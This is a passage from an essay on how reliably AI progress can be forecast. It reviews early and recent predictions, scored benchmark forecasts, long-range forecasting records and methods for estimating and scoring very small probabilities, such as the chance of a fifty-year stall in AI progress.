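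One question described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid one, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. On average, experts gave the slow scenario a 28% chance and the rapid one 23%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario.

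The Institute first reported these figures as the chances of each scenario. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the question asked which of the three would be the best match, so someone who thought all three unlikely still had to divide 100% among them. A more serious objection was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030, so the answers were predicted vote shares. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote doesn't think the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. The Institute accepted the criticism and changed its report's wording.

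The corrected figures still give some information about probability. A person's expected vote share for a scenario equals the chance they assign to a randomly chosen panel member picking it. This equals the chance they assign to the scenario itself if the whole panel would agree about what had happened by 2030, but the two can differ widely if the panel would be split. For example, someone could be certain that 2030 will look moderate but expect a quarter of the panel to call it slow and another quarter to call it rapid. Their answers would be almost identical to the average.

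The choice of scenarios matters more than this dispute for judging the chance of a stall. The slow scenario is a world in which AI has less effect than its supporters hope, which could happen even if AI improved every year. None of the three scenarios resembles the OECD's plateau, so the 28% would not be an estimate of the chance of that plateau even if the figure's meaning were clear.

### The early optimists

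The early record of AI forecasting is poor. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many published predictions to their original sources. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having real aesthetic value. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be redesigning themselves by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to about 1994, give or take ten years.

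Some of the best-known predictions are more reasonable than they sound. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep an advantage in work on rough ground, face-to-face services and some kinds of problem solving. People also repeat bold statements more often than cautious ones, so a collection of famous quotations will make the forecasters of the period look more confident than they were.

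A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists is a fairer sample. About 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer. The 59% who expected them by 2022 were too optimistic by any demanding definition of adult human intelligence, and the other 42% were right.

After the early 1970s, researchers became much more careful. John McCarthy, who had named the field, said in 1977 that the work needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years, a range too wide to be much use for planning.

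### Forecasts scored since 2021

Recent forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged a contest to predict scores on four benchmarks. At the time, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the forecasters expected the top score to reach 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, which they had not expected until about 2025. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a broad exam, but overestimated it on a test of how well models cope with deliberately altered images.

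Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the next large set of forecasts, made by 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them expected AI to beat people at every task by 2030. Their forecasts were close on research-level mathematics, too low on cybersecurity, somewhat too high on one coding benchmark, and too low by almost half on revenue. They did not consistently overestimate progress, though such a group ought to be the most likely to do so.

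Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts by several groups with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

| Forecast | Who made it | Predicted | Result |
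|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding), end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's 421 forecasters | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
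| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

The largest misses were in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) had reported that the median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve one by December 2027.

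Todd offers two explanations for these errors. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so many people guessed a pace between the old and the new. Todd also misread the benchmark curves, on which a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd and most other forecasters were roughly right about the wider economy. They expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now, and there hasn't been one.

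Some forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own forecasts for 2025 and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year in the scenario takes about 18 months. For example, they had predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace.

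Lifland and Kokotajlo got 65% by averaging by category, but averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The figure also depends on which forecast is used for METR's time horizons. Progress there was 1.04 times the pace in the forecasters' central model, but 0.66 times the pace in the graph they published, which contained an error. The scenario did underestimate OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, which it put at $18 billion when the real figure was about $20 billion. Overall, progress fell about a third short of this scenario, the most aggressive well-known forecast. That is quite a mild error compared with that of contestants in 2021, who underestimated the gain on MATH more than sevenfold.

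The recent underestimates don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI, because nearly all of these forecasts cover the same few years of the same boom. One surprise, such as the success of training models to reason, can make dozens of them wrong together. Todd and the *AI 2027* forecasters also graded their own forecasts, although both published their misses. A similar review in 2030 could find that everyone had extrapolated too far, as Simon's generation did. The S-curve fit of February 2026 was another underestimate, and its failure doesn't show that the next prediction of a plateau will fail.

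In the RAND review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that estimates of AGI's arrival from surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved earlier. They take this agreement as a sign that the shift is real. But the people behind all these methods saw the same new AI models come out, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be. Sarma and colleagues also say that too few of the field's forecasts have resolved to check its calibration. Only a handful of fifty-year AI forecasts, such as the 1972 poll, have resolved.

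### Forecasts over decades

Forecasts on other subjects have a longer record, but it is also limited. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?* (2019), Muehlhauser looked for studies of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that they reveal very little about how well people can forecast that far ahead. Most old forecasts are too vague to score. Few included probabilities, so nobody can check whether events called 90% likely happened 90% of the time. There is also usually no simple prediction rule to compare the forecasts with, so a high score may only mean that the questions were easy.

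In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright had a panel judge the list in 2002, and it found that fewer than half had arrived, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had. The failed forecasts included artificial moons to light up large areas at night. Kahn and Wiener did best in the field closest to AI, but this was partly luck, because chips kept improving for the whole period and rockets didn't.

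For a 2018 study, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory collected forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and asked experts to grade them using public information. The forecasts were quite accurate overall, though those about gathering and processing information were much more accurate than those about weapons and other technologies meant to have physical effects. Military equipment takes decades to develop, which probably helped, because a well-informed person in 1995 could already see prototypes of what armies would be using in 2020. People forecasting the AI of 2076 don't have that advantage.

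In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Philip Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues ran the most careful test of forecasts over 25 years. They scored the probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 that particular countries would acquire nuclear weapons and that national borders would change within 5, 10 and 25 years. The group chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance.

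Specialists made better forecasts than generalists about nuclear weapons, but not about borders, even over short periods. Accuracy also fell faster on borders as forecasts looked further ahead. This is modest evidence that if expertise improves forecasts five years ahead, it can still improve them 25 years ahead. AI experts have not clearly shown that their expertise helps over five years, because their forecasts since 2021 have been better than superforecasters' but still poor on dates.

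### Whether, when and how much

Predicting whether a slow-moving thing will change at all is much easier than predicting when or by how much. Suppose that 100 countries have no nuclear weapons and two of them build some within 25 years. A forecaster who says "no" for every country will be right 98% of the time without showing insight into any of them. A high score on such questions therefore mostly shows that the forecaster knows how rare change is. Specialists can show skill only by giving higher chances to the two countries that build weapons.

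Forecasters can get the direction of AI progress right just by noticing which way things usually go. Anyone who has predicted at the start of each decade since the 1950s that AI would make some progress has been right every time, or five times out of seven if the two winters count as stalls. Predicting the date or the amount of progress requires understanding how fast the causes of progress are working. Simon was right that a computer would become the best chess player in the world, but his date was off by thirty years. Steinhardt's forecasters were right that scores on MATH would rise but badly wrong about how much.

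Forecasters' errors about dates are a weak reason to doubt those who expect some AI progress by 2076. They could be wrong by decades about when general intelligence will arrive and still be right that AI will not stall for the whole period. These errors matter more for estimates of a lasting halt, because estimating its chance requires judging whether AI will reach a limit in, say, 2045 or 2095, and forecasters have done worst at this kind of judgement.

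Experts sometimes misjudge even the easy question of whether a technology will keep improving. In the 1960s, after airliners had been getting faster for decades, US officials expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990, but airlines flew only a few Concordes. The long run of correct predictions did not help those officials foresee this, because predicting further progress is right every year until progress stops. Such a record is also too short to show whether a forecaster who puts the risk of a stall at 1% or one who puts it at 0.01% is closer to the truth.

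The scored forecasts are most useful for the first year of the period. A stall lasting all fifty years would have to start with no progress in 2027, and people have now tested many one-year predictions about AI. On all five benchmarks in Epoch AI's 2025 exercise, the median forecaster correctly expected a clear gain, and the errors were much smaller than the gains. A forecaster who expects measurable progress in 2027 is therefore relying on a short but relevant record. If 2027 brings no progress, forecasting the other 49 years means predicting how long a stalled AI field takes to recover, and there is no comparable record of such predictions.

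## How low a probability the evidence can justify

Most of the evidence makes a stall lasting the whole period unlikely, but how unlikely is much harder to say. Simple models give anything from less than 0.01% to several percent, depending on the assumptions about how stalls begin and end. A probability of 1% means one stall in a hundred comparable periods, and 0.1% means one in a thousand. Nobody has even a hundred such periods to examine, so either estimate has to rest on something other than a count of past stalls.

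### The rule of three

The rule of three is a quick way to put an upper bound on the rate of an event that has never happened. If each of n cases independently has the same chance p of failing, the chance that none fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If p were any higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound.

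Drug regulators use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the rate of side effects that no patient in a trial has had. A trial of 300 patients gives a bound of 1%, and a bound of 0.1% takes 3,000 patients. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The bound is the highest rate that fits the data reasonably well, and the true rate may be far lower.

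AI has had one complete fifty-year span since 1956. For a single case, 3/n is more than 100%, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 95%, which is nearly useless. Shorter spans give tighter bounds, and they are relevant because a fifty-year stall would require both the first year and the first decade to pass without significant progress.

| Length of one case | Cases since 1956, if none was empty | 95% upper bound on the chance that the next is empty |
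|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1 | 95% |
| 10 years | 7 | 35% |
| 1 year | 70 | 4% |

In the last row, the chance of a whole-period stall is no more than about 4%, provided that every year since 1956 brought significant progress and that 2027 resembles those years. Both conditions are doubtful. To get from 4% to 1%, a forecaster must also think that a stall which lasted through 2027 would have at most a one-in-four chance of lasting the other 49 years. To get to 0.1%, that chance must be at most about one in forty. These may be sensible judgements about how fields recover, but forecasters can't derive them from any record of AI progress.

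Other technologies could add cases, but the bound would reach 1% only with 300 cases in which a technology was improving at the start of a fifty-year period and didn't stall during it. Related technologies wouldn't count as separate cases. For example, solar panels and computer chips both gained from better ways of processing silicon.

People make well-founded estimates of the probability of much rarer events. Experts put the chance that a large asteroid hits the Earth in a given year at about one in a billion. They reached that figure by reasoning from what they knew about asteroids, not by watching for three billion years. A very low probability for an AI stall also has to come from an argument, and can be no more reliable than that argument.

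### When the argument might be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only the probability of the event if the calculation's argument is sound. Let X be the event and A the statement that the argument is sound. The probability that people actually want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose an argument gives a whole-period stall a 0.1% chance. Suppose also that the argument has a 5% chance of being wrong, and that a stall would have a 10% chance in that case. The overall probability is

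0.001 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.00595, or about 0.6%.

More than four-fifths of this total comes from the possibility of error. Even if a better model cut the 0.1% to 0.01%, the total would still be about 0.5%.

Serious errors in published papers are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retraction catches only some flaws. About 11% of statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying. An argument about what investors and governments will do in the 2060s is surely less secure than a typical paper in medicine, so 5% is probably too low.

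Ord and colleagues distinguish errors in the calculation, the model and the background theory. The arithmetic in a forecast of AI stalls is easy to check, so errors in the model and the theory are the bigger worries. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out reactions involving one form of lithium. A forecaster who assumes that halts last twenty years on average could be making a similar modelling error. Lord Kelvin's error was in the background theory, since he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old when nobody knew about radioactive heating. A forecast of AI stalls could be wrong in the same way if stalls have a cause that nobody has thought of.

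A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. The safety case for an American particle collider relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people would find themselves on a surviving planet even if such disasters were common, so survival was weaker evidence than it seemed. After correcting the mistake, they put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original limit of two in a billion.

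The overall figure is very sensitive to the two extra inputs. In this table the argument itself always gives 0.1%.

| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if a stall then has a 1% chance | If 10% | If 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.11% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.15% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0.28% | 2.1% | 6.1% |

Ord and colleagues concede that nobody is likely to have accurate values for these inputs. A critic can therefore object that the formula replaces one poorly supported number with three. The formula can also produce absurd results. In a lottery with ten million tickets and one winner, someone who allows a 5% chance of having misunderstood the lottery, and a 10% chance of winning in that case, would put a ticket's chance of winning at 0.5%. If the buyers of all ten million tickets reasoned this way, their estimates would imply 50,000 winners.

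The lottery buyers are wrong to use 10%, because even if someone has rigged the lottery, there is no reason to think they rigged it in favour of this ticket. A fifty-year stall is a little like that ticket. If the usual reasoning about AI is badly wrong, progress might stop in 2040, stop for eight years, or go much faster than anyone expects. Very few of the possible mistakes lead to fifty years without progress starting in January 2027. The comparison isn't perfect, because some mistakes, such as overlooking a hard limit on present methods, would favour an early and long stall. Still, if the argument is wrong, a 1% to 3% chance of a fifty-year stall seems easier to defend than 10%. With a 5% to 20% chance that the argument is wrong, the total probability of such a stall would be roughly 0.15% to 0.7%.

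A second, independent argument would justify a lower probability. If two such arguments each have a 5% chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. The physicists who assessed the risk from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider tried this with three arguments, each meant to hold even if the one before it failed. Arguments for continued AI progress are less independent. A long record of progress, many developers and many cheap ways to improve AI are separate reasons to expect more progress, but one well-enforced worldwide ban could stop it despite all three.

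### Multiplying many steps

Some forecasters have given equally low probabilities to AI succeeding. In 2023 Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2043 at 0.4%. They meant AI that could do nearly any human task for no more than $25 an hour. Their paper, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, lists ten necessary steps and multiplies their probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suitable algorithms got 60%, a fast enough way to train them 40%, and cheap enough computing 16%. The result is low because it multiplies ten probabilities, which individually range from 16% to 95%.

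Parts of this are now out of date. The 40% reflected a belief that AI would have to learn many jobs by acting in the real world and waiting for the results. Sanders, for example, found it hard to imagine a program becoming the world's best swimming instructor by practising on children. That difficulty remains for physical work, but developers have since made rapid progress by training models on software and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. The 16% was the chance that hardware and software together would become at least 100,000 times more cost-efficient. The price of achieving a fixed benchmark score has recently fallen about 13-fold a year, and at that rate a 100,000-fold fall would take four and a half years. Benchmarks don't test whole jobs, so the step isn't complete, but 16% now looks much too low.

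The forecast runs to 2043, so it may still prove correct. Treating those three steps as certain and leaving the other seven unchanged would raise the product to about 10%, 26 times the original figure. That is still low for a forecast that assumes the three main technical obstacles have been overcome.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the method "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that it required too many things to happen together. For example, very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five random quantities is above average by requiring each of them to be above its own average. The true chance is 1 in 2, but the method gives 1 in 32. Sanders replied that the paper multiplied conditional probabilities, each taking earlier successes into account. That is the correct formula for the chance that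 all ten steps happen, but it underestimates the chance of AGI if AGI could arrive without one of them.

Conditional probabilities are also hard to judge. Another critic, in a discussion with Sanders, noted that the paper gave the technical steps only about a 1% chance of being complete before 2043. If they were complete by then, they would probably be finished only shortly before, which would leave little time for a war or a new law to derail AGI. But removing every derailment step would raise the paper's estimate only from 0.4% to about 1%.

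In a forum exchange about AGI, one participant made an even bolder claim, putting the chance of AGI within fifty years at between 0.5% and 1%. The participant said that another, who had first written "less than 15%", privately held much the same view. The two had discussed the question, so their agreement adds little evidence. One reason they gave was that AI was advancing no faster than its average since 1945, which nobody could plausibly say now.

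Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* gives a well-known example of the problem. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best an even chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, while prediction markets gave 75%. Arbital suggests that when people imagine an event they think unlikely, they change their other beliefs much less than they would if they saw it happen. They also avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look improbable.

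Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates had also drawn this criticism, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Later, in the debate over *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, he objected that it was premature to call the method a fallacy based on two examples, of which only Silver's had clearly failed. His objection is fair, because nobody seems to have checked a large set of such estimates against what happened.

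Low estimates for an AI stall come from the same kind of multiplication. Suppose the first decade has a 2% chance of being empty, and each later decade has a 50% chance of being empty if all the earlier ones were. The chance that all five are empty is then 0.125%. But each empty decade makes a persistent cause more likely, so the later chances should rise. If they are 50%, 70%, 85% and 95%, the chance of five empty decades is 0.57%, more than four times as high.

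*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* observes that adding probabilities can also mislead, because a long list of separate ways for something to happen can make it look too likely. If a forecaster thinks of ten causes of a whole-period stall and gives each 0.1% because anything smaller feels overconfident, the total is 1%. That is ten times too high if each cause really has a 0.01% chance.

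### Stating and scoring tiny probabilities

Most people are bad at judging probabilities this small. The Forecasting Research Institute explains in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight once someone asks them to think about it. One of the Institute's employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, said that forecasting low probabilities "is very little studied". Estimates this small can also change without new evidence about the event itself. One forum writer put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at no more than 0.1%, by comparing it with the chance of a third-party candidate becoming US president. The writer then learned that forecasters had once given such a candidate 1 chance in 5,000, and cut the estimate to 0.02%, while saying that nothing about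 AI had changed.

Using words instead of numbers would probably be worse. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Barbara Mellers, Jeffrey Friedman and others found that replacing the numbers in geopolitical forecasts with phrases or a few broad categories made the forecasts less accurate. Friedman said that precision helped most with very rare events. But those forecasters could learn from their results, which nobody has yet done with fifty-year forecasts of AI.

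Scoring forecasts can do little to fill the gap in the evidence. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better.

| Score and outcome | Forecast of 0.1% | Forecast of 1% |
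|---|---|---|
| Brier, no stall | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| Brier, stall | 0.998 | 0.980 |
| Log, no stall | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Log, stall | −6.9 | −4.6 |

If the stall doesn't happen, the two forecasters get almost the same score. An observer who trusted them equally at the start should then favour the one who said 0.1% by only 50.2% to 49.8%.

The log score at least penalizes badly overconfident forecasters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it when the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities matters, since anyone who says 0% and is wrong gets a score of minus infinity. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the Brier score penalizes such forecasters too little. If an event happens 1% of the time, someone who always says 0%, which rules out a real danger, will get a better average Brier score than someone who always says 3%.

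With enough cases, scores can distinguish between forecasts of rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) simulated events with a true probability of 0.1% and measured how often each score distinguished between forecasts, using 2,000 to 20,000 cases. Seismologists can get that many cases by dividing a map into small cells. For AI, even 300 consecutive fifty-year periods would take 15,000 years.

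If AI makes a significant gain in early 2027, we will know within months that there is no whole-period stall, but we will learn almost nothing about whether 1% or 0.1% was the better forecast. If no such gain comes, we won't be able to settle the forecast until the end of 2076. In the research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), forecasters rated the effectiveness of long-term forecasts as an important question, but the least feasible one on the list to study.

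Some of the events that could cause a stall would also leave nobody to score forecasts, so forecasters who care about their scores have a reason to report a lower probability than they believe. Suppose someone believes that a stall has a 0.4% chance, and that half of that comes from wars so destructive that no one would check old predictions. They would get the best expected score by forecasting about 0.2%, because only the other half would be scored.

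Even if everyone survives, people could disagree about what counts as "significant" progress. After forty years of stagnation, an AI company could present a 4% fall in running costs as a breakthrough, and a disappointed investor could dismiss a tenfold fall as routine. Judges in 2076 would also have forgotten, or never known, what the systems of 2026 were like. Forecasters need to write down the tests, the price measure and the smallest gain that counts. They should also keep a working copy of an openly available model from 2026 so that someone can repeat the comparison.

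### Making the forecast easier to check

One alternative to waiting for outcomes is to score forecasters on how well they predict another group's answers. Karger and colleagues proposed this method, called reciprocal scoring, in 2021. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a test of it on questions whose outcomes could be checked. People under reciprocal scoring were significantly more accurate than people who received no score. They were only slightly less accurate than people scored on the real outcomes, and that difference could have been due to chance.

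*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the results of a related measure used in the 2022 tournament on global catastrophes. The fifth of superforecasters who best predicted other people's answers put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The better predictors may have understood their opponents' arguments and had good reasons to reject them, or the worst predictors may just have been careless with small numbers. The method also can't expose a mistake that everyone shares, and failing to foresee a fifty-year stall would probably be such a mistake.

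Questions about shorter periods that bear on the fifty-year question are more promising. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked people who disagree about existential risk to settle in advance which near-term events would change their minds. Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.3% chance to a stall over the whole fifty years and a 2% chance to no progress in 2027. Dividing the first number by the second shows that, if 2027 passes without progress, the forecaster would have to raise the estimate of a stall to 15%. If 15% seems too high or too low, at least one of the first two numbers is wrong, and the forecaster can check this today. Forecasters can also test the 2% by making similar one-year forecasts for many other technologies.

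Ord and colleagues similarly suggest checking whether a model of rare disasters also gives the right number of small ones. If halts begin at a rate of 1% a year, a hundred technologies resembling AI should see about one new halt each year, and a historian could count them. It would be even more useful to know how long those halts lasted. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a second team attack the estimate. Here, that team would try to write the most believable history of a fifty-year stall, and the forecasters would have to explain what was wrong with it.

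A range is more honest than a single figure, but its average can depend heavily on the method used. Suppose a forecaster thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 3% are equally good estimates. The ordinary average is about 1%, nearly all of which comes from the highest estimate. This is the right average to use if each estimate is equally likely to be correct. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of their product, is only about 0.14%, and it falls to zero if anyone in a group says 0%. Forecasters who publish a range should therefore say how likely they think its top end is.

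It also helps to state beforehand what would change one's mind. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, asks people who believe in a fundamental limit on language models to name something the models will never do, and to admit the mistake if they do it. From about 2018 to 2021, Carlini wrongly thought the models were toys, and now argues for very wide margins of error. Yet even in the more pessimistic of Carlini's two scenarios for the following five years, models improve in ordinary ways and costs fall considerably.

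People who think a stall is nearly impossible should also say in advance what evidence would raise their estimate. If they can't think of any, they probably haven't worked out what the estimate depends on. A forecaster might promise to go from 0.1% to at least 5% if, over all of 2027, the best scores on an agreed set of unsolved tasks don't improve and the cost of reaching the old scores falls by less than a tenth. Signs of a lasting cause, such as a treaty that the United States and China both enforce or the loss of the factories that make advanced chips, should count for more than one bad year.
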